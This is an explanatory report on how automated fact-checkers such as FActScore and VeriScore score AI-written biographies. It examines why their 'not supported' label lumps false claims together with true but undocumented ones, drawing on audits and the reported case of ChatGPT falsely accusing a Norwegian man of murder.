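# Unsupported versus false claims in automated fact-checking of biographies

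## How does an automated fact-checker score a biography?

An automated fact-checker measures how much of an AI-written biography is supported by a chosen body of text, usually English Wikipedia or web search results. It splits the biography into short statements, looks up evidence for each one, labels it, and reports the share labelled as supported. Researchers use that share to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and sometimes to train them. In an invented example, a model writes, "Agnete Rosdal was a Danish botanist who published a catalogue of Faroese mosses in 1938, taught at a girls' school in Odense and played the cello." Wikipedia, in this example, has four lines on Rosdal. According to those lines, she was a Danish botanist whose catalogue of Faroese mosses came out in 1934. They contain nothing about teaching or music.

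Most automated fact-checkers today use a method descended from *FACTSCORE* (2023). Min, Krishna and colleagues asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages and paid freelance fact-checkers to label every statement. That cost about four dollars a biography, so they also built a program to imitate the fact-checkers. The three systems scored 42.5 percent (InstructGPT), 58.3 percent (ChatGPT) and 71.5 percent (the search-based PerplexityAI), but all are now several generations out of date. Checking claim by claim is still in use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, in conversations users had flagged for factual errors, the new model's individual claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3 percent less often because it made more claims per response.

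### From sentence to verdict

The program first has a language model split the text into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information. The Rosdal sentence yields six: she was Danish; she was a botanist; she published a catalogue of Faroese mosses; the catalogue came out in 1938; she taught at a girls' school in Odense; she played the cello. If the program judged the sentence as a whole, one wrong date would make it reject all six claims. Min and colleagues found that 40 percent of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information.

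Real splitters divide text less neatly than this, and their claims can overlap. The worked examples in the 2023 instructions split one clause about the astronaut Michael Collins into several claims: he was the Command Module Pilot, he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. Splitting Rosdal's school post the same way gives three claims: she taught, she taught at a girls' school, and she taught at a girls' school in Odense. If the evidence doesn't mention her teaching, all three fail.

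The program then retrieves passages from its knowledge source, the text it checks claims against. The 2023 program divides Wikipedia articles into passages of up to 256 tokens, or word pieces, and fetches the five that best match the claim. Lage and Ostermann (2025), who rebuilt the program with openly available models in *OpenFActScore*, explain that the search query joins the person's name to the claim, which helps when the claim refers to the person only as "she". The program searches only the person's own article, whereas the human fact-checkers had instructions to search all of Wikipedia. This difference can decide a claim's label. For example, the article on the newspaper *Românul* lists Zamfir Arbore among its staff, but Arbore's own article does not mention the job.

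How much all this finds depends on coverage, the chance that a true claim about a person is in the knowledge source and that the search turns it up there. For a sparsely documented person such as Rosdal, coverage is low however good the search is. (Scores for all three of the 2023 systems fell as the people became rarer.)

The verifier, the model or person that compares a claim with the evidence, then labels the claim. In the automated version, the prompt consists of the retrieved passages, the claim, and the question "True or False?". "True" counts as supported and "False" as not supported. The label is therefore about support even though the question is about truth, and the verifier has no third answer for passages that are irrelevant to the claim.

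Without useful evidence, a verifier may rely on associations from its training. Three versions of the 2023 checker accepted the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although a Wikipedia passage describes him as a Canadian architect. To address this, Min and colleagues added a statistical test of how well a claim's wording fits the source text, and in some versions a claim had to pass both this test and the original check. They also examined 30 wrong verdicts from the version that was best at judging single claims, and in 70 percent of them the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim.

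Some newer verifiers skip the search when they are confident enough. *EAVer* (2026) presents an agent that groups claims by the person or thing they concern and labels a group without searching if it has high confidence in every claim. This saves searches, but the labels then depend on the verifier's own memory, which is likely to contain the least about people like Rosdal.

### The formula and what it assumes

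For a biography $y$ with a set of atomic claims $A_y$, and a knowledge source $C$, the score is

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{I}[a\text{ is supported by }C]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. The score of a model $M$ is the average over a set of prompts $X$, where $M_x$ is the model's response to prompt $x$:

$$\text{FActScore}(M)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}[f(M_x)\mid M_x\text{ responds}]$$

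The score is the share of claims that are supported, averaged over the prompts that the model answers. Three of Rosdal's six claims have support, so the sentence scores 50 percent. If the splitter divides the claim about the school post into three, the score drops to three out of eight, or 37.5 percent, even though the biography is unchanged. This can be called a "two-way score" because the formula allows only two outcomes for each claim.

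The average excludes prompts that the model declines to answer; ChatGPT declined about 14 percent of the prompts. Completeness does not raise the score either, so a model that wrote only "Agnete Rosdal was a Danish botanist" would score 100 percent. Min and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the share of refusals and the number of claims per biography next to the score.

The human fact-checkers also labeled claims irrelevant if they strayed from the subject or elaborated on something already found unsupported. The published scores add up only if the denominator includes these claims. For ChatGPT, 50.0 / (50.0 + 27.5 + 8.3) gives the 58.3 percent. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) applies four claim-checking tools, one of which leaves irrelevant claims out of its score, so two tools can score the same biography differently even if they label every claim the same way.

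Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the definition:

- Whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate.
- Every claim matters equally.
- The pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.

FActScore uses biographies and Wikipedia because they come reasonably close to meeting its three assumptions: that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every claim has equal weight. Pairs of fact-checkers labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88 to 96 percent of it, depending on the system. But about 70 percent of their disagreements arose because support really was debatable. For instance, Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer has "inventor" in its title, while its text dates the first metal detector to some forty years before his patent. Wikipedia can also contradict itself, as when its article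 on the Australian politician Tim Fischer gave both 2009 and 2008 as the year he started a posting as ambassador. Equal weight is the boldest assumption, since it makes a claim about Rosdal's profession count exactly as much as one about her cello.

Min and colleagues hold that truthfulness should depend on a source that readers consider trustworthy, so they measure whether that source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true in general. This makes the task feasible for a program, which can compare a claim with a text but cannot investigate a person's life directly. It also lets people choose a different source. Their Python package on PyPI, *FActScore*, uses a copy of English Wikipedia from April 2023 unless the user supplies something else.

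Whether a claim is "supported" can differ from whether it is true, and the usual accuracy tests for these programs do not detect the difference. For each of the three 2023 systems, the best version of the automated checker came within two points of the human score. But the humans followed the same rule about missing evidence, so their agreement with the program does not show how many of the rejected claims were true.

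The absolute score also depends on which software computes it. Lage and Ostermann rescored biographies from ten models with open software and got nearly the same ranking, with a correlation above 0.99. But GPT-4's biographies scored 50.1 percent, compared with 73.1 and 59.9 percent under the two original versions of the software.

### Four cases, two labels

A claim can be supported, contradicted or unresolved when compared with the evidence. It is supported if the evidence states or clearly implies all of it, including names, dates and places. It is contradicted if the evidence states something incompatible with it, and unresolved if the evidence does neither. The labels vary between papers. For the last two, *LLMpedia* (2026) uses "refuted" and "insufficient", and *ElementCheck* (2026) uses "refute" and "not enough evidence". Some schemes, including *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024),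 also label a claim unresolved when pieces of evidence conflict.

The meaning of "not supported" varies between studies. In the 2023 scheme, it means that Wikipedia "either contradicts or does not contain any evidence" for the claim, and fact-checkers were instructed to choose it whenever the information was not in Wikipedia. *EAVer* uses "unsupported" in the same broad sense. In the human audit that Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, "Not supported" covers only contradicted claims, and "Cannot tell from evidence" covers claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. From here on, "not supported" has the broad meaning.

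A claim is false if it does not match the world, whatever any source contains, and none of these labels means that. Suppose that a staff register in an Odense archive proves Rosdal taught there, and that she never played the cello. Claims about her can then be true or false, and documented or undocumented, which gives four cases.

| Case | Claim about Rosdal | Evidence in the article | Three-way label | Two-way label |
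|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, documented | She was a botanist | States it | Supported | Supported |
| False, documented | The catalogue came out in 1938 | Gives 1934 | Contradicted | Not supported |
| True, undocumented | She taught at a girls' school in Odense | None | Unresolved | Not supported |
| False, undocumented | She played the cello | None | Unresolved | Not supported |

The two-way label separates true, documented claims from everything else. It groups a demonstrably wrong date with a job that Rosdal really held, so the sentence scores 50 percent although four of its six claims are true. A third label would separate out the wrong date, but it would still not distinguish the claim about the school from the claim about the cello, because the verifier has no evidence about either.

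The table assumes that the article is accurate and that the search works. If the article is wrong, the fact-checker can count a false claim as supported. If the search misses the relevant passage, the fact-checker treats a true claim as if the article didn't contain it.

True claims are sometimes missing from the source a fact-checker uses. ChatGPT wrote that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, *Cut*; Min and colleagues found no mention of it in Wikipedia, then found the book on Google Books. Amatya and colleagues (October 2026) observe that more recent tools still give a true claim without retrieved support the same label as a false one. Sorting claims into supported, contradicted and inconclusive does not necessarily change the score. *It's All Training* (2026) uses these three labels but divides the number of supported claims by the total, so an inconclusive claim lowers the score as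 much as a contradicted one.

Later tools were meant to leave fewer claims undocumented by searching the web instead of Wikipedia. Song and colleagues' VeriScore, like the earlier tool SAFE, sends each claim to Google Search. Its verifier gets up to ten results, each with a title, a snippet and a link. It too uses only two labels, a choice made after a trial in which contradicted claims were rare. When Amatya and colleagues checked one small model's biographies, average precision was 35.1 percent against web search and 14.0 percent against the subjects' Wikipedia articles.

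### Opinions are not unresolved claims

An unresolved claim still has an answer. The register in Odense could settle where Rosdal taught, but no archive could prove or disprove that she "was the most gifted botanist of her generation." *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) checks only statements that evidence could in principle verify or refute.

The 2023 method has no separate category for opinions. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because they contain few opinions, but some still appeared. They examined 30 not-supported claims from PerplexityAI by hand and found that five were subjective, including a journalist's tribute to the actor Chadwick Boseman, copied from Wikipedia without attribution. Some claims labeled not-supported are therefore opinions rather than errors or undocumented truths. Song and colleagues' splitter leaves out opinions,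 advice and fiction before any checking starts. The remaining claims can still be too vague to look up. Their fact-checkers could not settle a claim about a 2019 systematic review on nicotine because it didn't identify the review.

An opinion can become checkable when it is attributed to someone. The splitting rules in *TriQua* (2026) exclude pure advice, but they turn a sentence reporting that critics described a film as thrilling into the claim that critics expressed a positive view. By the same rule, "colleagues considered Rosdal the most gifted botanist of her generation" is a factual claim about her colleagues. A verifier with only four lines of Wikipedia to check against would have to leave that claim unresolved.

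## Why do most verifiers use only two labels?

The label for unresolved claims is older than the two-way score. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced 185,445 short claims for developing and testing fact-checking programs, all made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators who did not know the original sentence labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences they based the label on. Their agreement was 0.68 by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

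Several later projects needed a yes-or-no answer, so they dropped the third label. Some left out the unresolved claims. *Claim Verification using a Multi-GAN based Model* (2021), for example, uses only FEVER's supported and refuted claims in its experiments. Others merged the unresolved claims with the refuted ones. *TRUE* (2022), which compares methods for judging whether a text is consistent with its source, counts FEVER's supported claims as consistent and all the rest as inconsistent. This makes sense for a summary, which should add nothing to its source, but a biography that a model writes from memory has no source text.

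### Merging because annotators disagreed

*HOVER* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) started with three labels and ended with two. The dataset has about 26,000 claims, each needing evidence from two to four Wikipedia articles. For most claims, five crowd workers each chose one of FEVER's three labels, using only the passages provided. The researchers kept a claim if at least three workers agreed on its label.

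Another annotator then labeled a sample of 100 claims, and only 63 percent of the new labels matched the majority label. Merging "refuted" and "not enough info" into "not supported" raised the match to 90 percent. Merging two labels can only remove disagreements between those two, so about 27 of the 37 mismatches were between "refuted" and "not enough info", and only about ten were over whether a claim was supported.

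An example from Jiang and colleagues shows why their annotators had trouble. The claim is that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director, and the evidence is that the English director Christopher Nolan directed *The Dark Knight* in 2010. (The film actually came out in 2008.) The right label is "not enough info", because Bale could have made another film that year with an American director, even though "English" seems to contradict "American". Jiang and colleagues wrote a long list of rules for such cases, but well-trained annotators still disagreed.

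This is a weaker reason for merging the labels in biographies, where the claims are much simpler. The average HoVer claim has between 19 and 32 tokens, depending on how many articles it draws on. Song and colleagues sampled 200 claims from the 2023 FActScore study and found an average length of seven words. Short claims have less room for nested descriptions, though some ambiguity remains. If Wikipedia dates Rosdal's moss catalogue to 1934, it contradicts "the catalogue came out in 1938" but does not clearly contradict "Rosdal published a catalogue in 1938", because she may have published two.

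Jiang and colleagues also said they accepted the simpler labels partly because they mainly wanted to test whether programs could find evidence scattered across several articles. Whether an unsupported claim is contradicted or unresolved matters little for that test, but it matters a great deal if readers will take the result as a measure of how often a model is wrong.

Min and colleagues had a similar concern about agreement when they designed FActScore in 2023. They decided against a separate label for partly supported sentences because its definition might be subjective and annotators might disagree about it. Splitting sentences into atomic claims largely removed the need for that label. Splitting didn't help with claims that Wikipedia doesn't cover, which they labeled "not supported".

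### Merging because contradictions were rare

For VeriScore, Song and colleagues first defined three outcomes, one of which has two forms. They treat a claim as a set of parts, such as an event, its date and its place, and compare each part with the search results:

- **Supported:** every part has at least one result that supports it and none that contradicts it.
- **Contradicted:** at least one part has a result that contradicts it and none that supports it.
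- **Inconclusive (a):** at least one part has no result either way.
- **Inconclusive (b):** at least one part has results on both sides.

These definitions overlap. "Rosdal published her catalogue in 1938 while teaching in Odense" has a contradicted date and an undocumented job, so it counts as both contradicted and inconclusive. The overlap disappears if each claim has only one part, and it no longer matters if the two labels are merged.

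Song and colleagues had three people label 320 claims to see how often each outcome occurs. GPT-4 had extracted the claims from language models' answers to prompts from eight datasets, only one of which consisted of biographies. All three people labelled the same 50 claims, and each labelled another 90 alone. The table compares their results with the labels in FEVER's training data, whose counts come from *Claim Verification using a Multi-GAN based Model*.

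| Outcome | FEVER training claims | VeriScore sample |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 80,035 (55.0%) | 176 (55.0%) |
| Contradicted | 29,775 (20.5%) | 9 (2.8%) |
| Unresolved | 35,639 (24.5%) | 135 (42.2%) |

FEVER and the VeriScore sample have the same share of supported claims, but 46 percent of the remaining claims are contradicted in FEVER, compared with 6 percent in the VeriScore sample. One likely reason is that people made FEVER's claims by altering Wikipedia sentences, which often produces a statement that Wikipedia contradicts, whereas a language model writing freely can add details that no search result mentions.

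Song and colleagues merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims because so few were contradicted. Unlike Jiang and colleagues, they had no serious problem with annotator disagreement. All three annotators chose the same label for 82 percent of the shared claims, and kappa was 0.73. But the sample had so few contradicted claims that these figures are weak evidence of how well people can tell a contradicted claim from an inconclusive one.

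Because contradictions are rare, it is reasonable to use a simpler classifier, since a label that applies to 3 percent of claims is hard to learn and rarely used. But their rarity also makes the merged label less informative about falsehood. If the 320 claims are typical, VeriScore almost never finds evidence against the claims it labels "unsupported".

Song and colleagues took 15 of the inconclusive claims and checked whether more thorough searching would settle them. Two were too vague to check. The full web page behind a search result confirmed one, and further searching found weak evidence against another. The other 11 remained inconclusive. The sample is small, but it suggests that short search snippets were not the main reason for the missing evidence.

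Their paper gives conflicting accounts of whether a third label makes automated verifiers less accurate. According to a footnote, the language models they tested did worse with three labels. According to an appendix, GPT-4o gave its most balanced results when it chose among three labels and the researchers then converted its answers to two for scoring. They then used GPT-4o to label training data for the smaller verifier they released, but converted those labels to two as well, so the data no longer distinguished contradicted claims from inconclusive ones.

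### Two labels in current tools

Two-label checking remains common in tools from 2025 and 2026. Lage and Ostermann's *OpenFActScore* (2025) keeps the 2023 labels, and *EAVer* (2026) uses a single "unsupported" label for both false claims and those that merely lack support. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues compared five methods for training models to be more factual, and scored biographies by VeriScore's counts of supported and unsupported claims. One of those methods, FactGRPO (2026), rewards a model partly for the share of its claims that are supported.

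*CoVer* (2026) uses a stronger word, "Refuted", for its second label. The program first combines the evidence into a provisional verdict. It keeps a "Refuted" verdict, but if the verdict is "Supported", a language model checks whether the best supporting passages directly and independently establish the claim. Passages that only repeat a rumour or concern a different person do not count. If the support fails this test, the program changes the verdict to "Refuted". For example, if the only page supporting the claim about Rosdal's teaching job turned out to be about another woman with the same surname, CoVer would label the claim "Refuted" even though no source contradicts it.

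Other recent tools have kept three labels, including *ElementCheck*, whose definitions closely follow those of Song and colleagues, and the training method in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The prompt in *LLMpedia* allows "refuted" only if the evidence explicitly states something incompatible with the claim. *LLMpedia* warns that a verifier without this rule labels claims refuted when the evidence doesn't address them, which inflates the rate of false claims.

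### The case for two labels

Disagreement among annotators and a shortage of contradicted claims are practical reasons for merging the labels. There is also an argument of principle, which would apply even if three labels were easy to assign:

1. The score promises only to measure agreement with a chosen source.
2. A writer should make only those statements about real people that a source supports.
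3. An unsourced claim about a real person is therefore a fault, even if it is true.

The first premise follows from the definition of FActScore, so giving no credit for Rosdal's real but undocumented school post is not a scoring error. But any reason to regard the missing support as a fault in the biography has to come from the second premise.

Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons contains a detailed version of the second premise. Under the policy as it stood in May 2024, editors were to remove contentious material about a living person immediately, without having to discuss it first, if it had no source or a poor one. This applied whether the material was negative, positive or neutral. The burden of evidence fell on the editor who wanted to include the material, so nobody had to show that it was false before removing it.

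The policy also excludes some true, documented claims. Editors may not use court records or other public documents to support claims about a living person, although they can sometimes cite such a document alongside a reliable source that discusses it. For people who are not well known, editors should include only what is relevant to the person's notability and take special care with anything that could damage a reputation. They must also seriously consider leaving out any suggestion that someone who is not a public figure committed a crime, unless a court has convicted that person.

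There are good reasons for such a rule. Readers usually cannot check a claim about a stranger's life, and the stranger suffers if it is wrong. A journalist who prints a guess about somebody's past has acted badly even if the guess is right. A chatbot's answer from memory arguably needs more caution than a Wikipedia article, because it has no citations and no editor reviews it before the user reads it.

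However, Wikipedia's rule is narrower than the two-way score. It covers living people and some who have recently died, so a botanist who published in 1934 would almost certainly fall outside it. The duty to remove material at once applies only to contentious claims. Other material needs a citation if somebody has challenged it or is likely to, and editors may remove it if it has none. The two-way score gives an unsourced accusation the same weight as an undisputed sentence about a teaching job, although only the accusation is urgent under Wikipedia's policy.

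### A private person called a murderer

The argument for two labels is strongest when an unsupported claim could do serious harm. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), the data protection organisation noyb reports that a Norwegian named Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT whether it had any information about him. ChatGPT described him as a convicted criminal who had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number and gender of his children. In March 2025, noyb announced that it had filed a complaint against OpenAI with the Norwegian data protection authority.

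Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children* reports that Holmen calls himself a "regular person" and has no public profile in Norway. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* notes that it is unclear how the model came to combine accurate details with an invented crime.

An automated fact-checker scoring this answer before the complaint became public would probably have found no source that contradicted the accusation, because nobody publishes a statement that a private person has never killed anyone. A human reader might reason that a double murder would have made the news, so the absence of reports counts against the story. The rule in LLMpedia's prompt doesn't allow this inference, because the verdict must be "insufficient" if the evidence doesn't mention something.

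A score that leaves out unresolved claims could be perfect for an answer that falsely accuses a man of murdering his children. The answer might contain six claims: his home town, his children, the two murders, the attempted murder, the conviction and the sentence. A search might confirm the home town and find nothing about the rest. The two-way score would then be one out of six, or 17 percent. Precision over resolved claims, which divides the supported claims by the total of supported and contradicted claims, would be one out of one, or 100 percent.

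A verifier could now label ChatGPT's claim about Holmen contradicted if it found the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, which describes the accusation as false. That evidence exists only because Holmen complained and journalists wrote about it, and most private people would have no such article.

The example is a strong reason not to ignore unresolved claims, but it does not show that a fact-checker should give them the same label as contradicted ones. A tool could label the accusation unresolved and still treat it as unacceptable, because it is a serious allegation without a source. Similarly, Wikipedia's policy requires editors to remove the sentence without first deciding whether it is true.

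### From "unsourced" to "error"

The sourcing norm justifies calling a claim unsourced and criticising the writer for including it, but not reporting that the writer got a fact wrong. Yet researchers often describe low scores as if they measured factual errors.

In the FActScore paper, Min and colleagues describe unsupported claims as errors. Their introduction cites three commercial language models' scores as evidence that such models are "riddled with errors", and they later describe the lower scores for rarer people as higher "error rates". But undocumented and irrelevant claims also lower these scores, so ChatGPT's score of 58.3 percent does not mean that the other 41.7 percent of its claims were false.

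The same shift appears when Min and colleagues look more closely at 30 not-supported claims from PerplexityAI. They put seven of them in a category called "page-level contradiction". One was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to charities, which they put there because his Wikipedia page didn't mention it. By this report's definitions, that claim is unresolved. They explain that the category often covers facts that Wikipedia should have mentioned if they were true. Inferring from Wikipedia's silence that a claim is false may be sensible in some cases, but calling this a "contradiction" makes it sound like direct evidence.

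Song and colleagues are more careful about how they interpret the "unsupported" label. They examined 40 claims that VeriScore had marked unsupported in GPT-4o's answers to general questions and its continuations of non-fiction books. They found no direct evidence against these claims and concluded that it is hard to tell with their system whether an unsupported claim is a hallucination. Amatya and colleagues, by contrast, call the number of supported claims in a response the number of "correct facts", which may lead readers to think the remaining claims are incorrect.

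Holmen's complaint depends on the distinction between false and unsupported claims, which this language blurs. noyb relied on the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and argued that ChatGPT had produced information about Holmen that was false, not merely unsourced. The details about his home town and children were true, though they may have been just as hard to verify as the murder story and raise a privacy concern of their own. A two-way verifier that found nothing about Holmen would have given all of these claims the same label.

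## How many "not supported" claims are true?

Nobody has directly measured what share of "not supported" claims are true, because that would mean finding out the truth about every rejected claim, including claims that no source mentions. Researchers have instead counted rejected claims that have support in other sources. In 2023, Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 rejected claims about little-known people and confirmed three. Figures that Amatya and colleagues published in October 2026 imply a larger share, about 32 percent, among one small model's claims that the person's Wikipedia article did not support. Neither figure can include facts that are missing from the web, such as Rosdal's job at the school in Odense.

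### Three routes to a wrong rejection

A fact-checker can reject a true claim because its knowledge source lacks the fact, the search misses it, or the verifier misreads the evidence. These problems need different fixes, since even a better verifier can't find a fact that the source doesn't contain.

Hibo Wardere's memoir was missing from Wikipedia altogether. In other cases, whether the source lacks a fact depends on how much text counts as the source. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, describe a generated biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which included the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore's program rejected the claim because Flaherty's Wikipedia article doesn't mention it, although the article on the film does. If the source is one article, it lacks the fact. If the source is all of Wikipedia,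 the search missed it. (A careless splitter can make matters worse by shortening the claim to "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which doesn't tell the search which film to look for.)

Even careful human writing contains many claims that an online source does not support. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) split the Wikipedia articles on 1,485 people, including everyone in the 2023 FActScore study, into claims. GPT-4o-mini then compared the claims in each introduction with the rest of the article, and the claims in the main text with the sources they cite. In the part of the data they analysed, 19.3 percent of the introductions' claims had no support in the rest of the article, and 26.5 percent of the main-text claims had none in the cited sources that were freely accessible. The unsupported claims in the introductions included many dates and places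 of birth and death. Many of the articles with unsupported main-text claims relied on books or paywalled journalism. Most of the unsupported claims are presumably true, though Walden and colleagues did not check. Human annotators who tried the same task agreed only moderately.

Shorter sources make the problem worse. *Multi-FAct* (2024) tested FActScore with non-English Wikipedia editions, whose articles are usually less comprehensive, and found that the score's error varied linearly with article length.

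SAFE rejected a model's claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays, although several paragraphs of his Wikipedia article support it. SAFE's search, which ran five Google queries and read three snippets from each, failed to find this evidence. The snippets described Gasalla as an actor, comedian and theatre director but did not clearly show that he had acted in many plays. Some also carried Google's notice that the words "career" and "plays" were missing from the page, which Zhao and colleagues think may have misled the verifier.

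Searches miss evidence even in a much smaller body of text. Walden and colleagues tested three standard search methods on single articles and single cited sources. With ten sentences returned per claim, the best method found 68 percent of the relevant sentences for claims from introductions and 87 percent for claims from the main text. Results were much worse when the evidence was spread over two or three sentences, as it is for a claim like "numerous plays". Searches can also return passages about someone or something with a similar name, which *R2VC* (2026) describes in its error categories as the most common retrieval failure.

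Even a simple claim can be misread. Min and colleagues tried a version of their program that turned each claim into a question and compared the answer with the claim. Samuel Oboh was both an architect and a vice president. The program turned the claim that he is an architect into a question about his job, got the answer "Vice President", and rejected the claim because the two job titles did not match.

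Two of these failures can also occur together. SAFE rejected the true claim that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. Its search failed to find that number, and the snippets it returned mentioned 50 nominations, the film's total across all awards, next to the words "Academy Awards". The verifier then mistook this total for the number of Academy Award nominations.

### The FActScore audits of 2023

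Min and colleagues realised that Wikipedia might lack true facts about obscure people. To see how often this happened, they randomly sampled 30 claims that ChatGPT had made about people in their "rare" and "very rare" categories and that human fact-checkers had labelled "not supported". Everyone in these categories had a Wikipedia page but scored below 1,000 on a measure that combined page views with mentions elsewhere in Wikipedia. They then searched the whole web and found support for three of the claims, or 10 percent.

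A sample of 30 leaves a lot of uncertainty. With $\hat p=0.1$, $n=30$ and $z=1.96$, the Wilson formula for a 95 percent confidence interval gives

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\approx 3.5\%\text{ to }25.6\%$$

So the share of such claims with support elsewhere on the web could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 26 percent.

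At least 10 percent of the 30 rejected claims are true, provided that the web sources were right about the three they confirmed. Some of the other 27 may also be true, because a web search cannot confirm a claim that nobody has put online. The interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling, so it doesn't account for true claims that the search missed.

Min and colleagues concluded that Wikipedia mentions most of the important information they could find elsewhere. However, a published memoir is more than a minor detail in its author's life.

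Their other audit, of 30 not-supported claims from PerplexityAI, looked at why fact-checkers had rejected them.

| What the audit found | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in Wikipedia contradicts the claim | 13 | 43.3% |
| The page doesn't mention something it should if true | 7 | 23.3% |
| The claim is subjective | 5 | 16.7% |
| The fact-checker chose the wrong label | 3 | 10.0% |
| The claim is irrelevant | 1 | 3.3% |
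| Wikipedia is inconsistent and wrong | 1 | 3.3% |

The 13 contradicted claims are probably false. For example, PerplexityAI wrote that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2023, while Wikipedia gives November 2020. It also called the baseball player Eric Hacker his league's Pitcher of the Year instead of its Pitcher of the Week.

The only evidence against the seven claims in the next row is that a page doesn't mention them, and the rule in *LLMpedia* would leave them unresolved. One was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Faye's article doesn't mention the film, and the film's article doesn't mention Faye. This is stronger evidence than the omission of a donation to charity, but neither article directly rules the role out.

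The three labelling errors were wrong rejections even by FActScore's own rules. The information was typically in another Wikipedia article, as with Zamfir Arbore's newspaper job, and the human annotators had missed it.

Contradictions were much more common here than in Song and colleagues' VeriScore sample, where they made up only 6 percent of the claims without support. One possible reason is that the FActScore fact-checkers could read whole articles, while the VeriScore annotators had short search results. The models and topics also differed. With only 30 claims, the 95 percent interval around the 43 percent figure runs from about 27 to 61 percent.

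### A larger check against the web

Zhao and colleagues had three annotators with full internet access judge 786 claims from 18 biographies written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o. FActScore's program matched the majority verdict on 70.0 percent of the claims, SAFE on 84.5 percent, and Zhao and colleagues' own program, BAFE, on 89.3 percent. BAFE first compares a claim with a Wikipedia page. If BAFE finds no support there, it rewrites the claim to make sense on its own, runs one Google search, and checks the claim against the titles and snippets of the top five results.

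BAFE's design allows a rough estimate of how many true claims the Wikipedia check rejected. Zhao and colleagues modelled its first stage on FActScore. If that stage gives the same verdicts as the FActScore program, the second stage can only change rejections to acceptances. BAFE agreed with the annotators on 152 more claims than FActScore did, so the second stage must have correctly accepted at least 152 rejected claims, or 19 percent of all 786. These would make up a larger share of the rejected claims, but Zhao and colleagues do not report how many FActScore rejected.

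This calculation also leaves out true claims that are undocumented. Annotators were instructed to mark a claim unsupported if they could not infer it from reliable sources, so a claim about Rosdal's teaching job would again have counted as unsupported.

### Is the search or the verifier at fault?

Min and colleagues' analysis of 30 wrong verdicts from their program puts most of the blame on the evidence.

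| Cause of the wrong verdict | Share |
|---|---|
| The retrieved passages contain no direct evidence | 70% |
| Other passages distract the verifier | 17% |
| The claim depends on missing context | 7% |
| The verifier misjudges the right passage | 3% |
| The human label is wrong | 3% |

However, this table covers both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, and most of this version's errors were wrong acceptances. The 70 percent is therefore not the share of wrong rejections that a better search would prevent. Also, "no direct evidence" does not always mean that the search missed a decisive passage. As Min and colleagues point out, checking whether an actor appeared in a film may require reading the whole page.

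*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports nearly the opposite pattern. One system gave the wrong verdict on 78 of 293 claims, and evidence was available for 62 of those 78. In 56 of the 62, the verifier had the complete evidence and still assigned the wrong label. Two errors occurred because the system dropped some of the evidence, and the other four were operational failures.

The two results are compatible because the tests differed. The 2026 experiment took its collections of text from the datasets' own annotations, so the evidence was much easier to find than on the open web. Many of the claims were also harder to judge than a typical line in a biography. Of the 56 misjudged claims, 33 came from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims that often require an inference from the evidence.

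The system's remaining 16 errors were on claims without evidence, which makes them more relevant to obscure people. It was wrong on 15 of 26 such claims when the collection contained evidence for a related claim, but on only one of 39 when it contained nothing on the subject. Related material seems to lead a verifier to verdicts that the evidence doesn't justify.

Human labels are also an imperfect standard for judging verifiers. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used language models to flag suspicious cases in fact-checking datasets, which the researchers then reviewed by hand. Of 344 cases, 159 were ambiguous and 117 had the wrong label. The verifier was clearly wrong in the other 68, or 20 percent.

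Having several people look for evidence can reduce such labelling errors. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators labelled each of the dataset's 1,913 claims. If one found evidence for or against a claim, that verdict overrode another annotator's "not enough info". The 2023 FActScore study had only one fact-checker per claim for 90 percent of its data, so one person's failure to find a passage could decide the label.

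### The same claims against the web and Wikipedia

Amatya and colleagues checked the same claims with the same verifier against two sources of evidence, the web and Wikipedia. They used biographies by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and by the five versions of it they had trained to be more factual. The comparison covers 489 people with Wikipedia articles. The web check followed VeriScore's usual procedure. For the Wikipedia check, the verifier received passages from the person's article in a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia, which the program had split into 25-word windows and searched by keyword.

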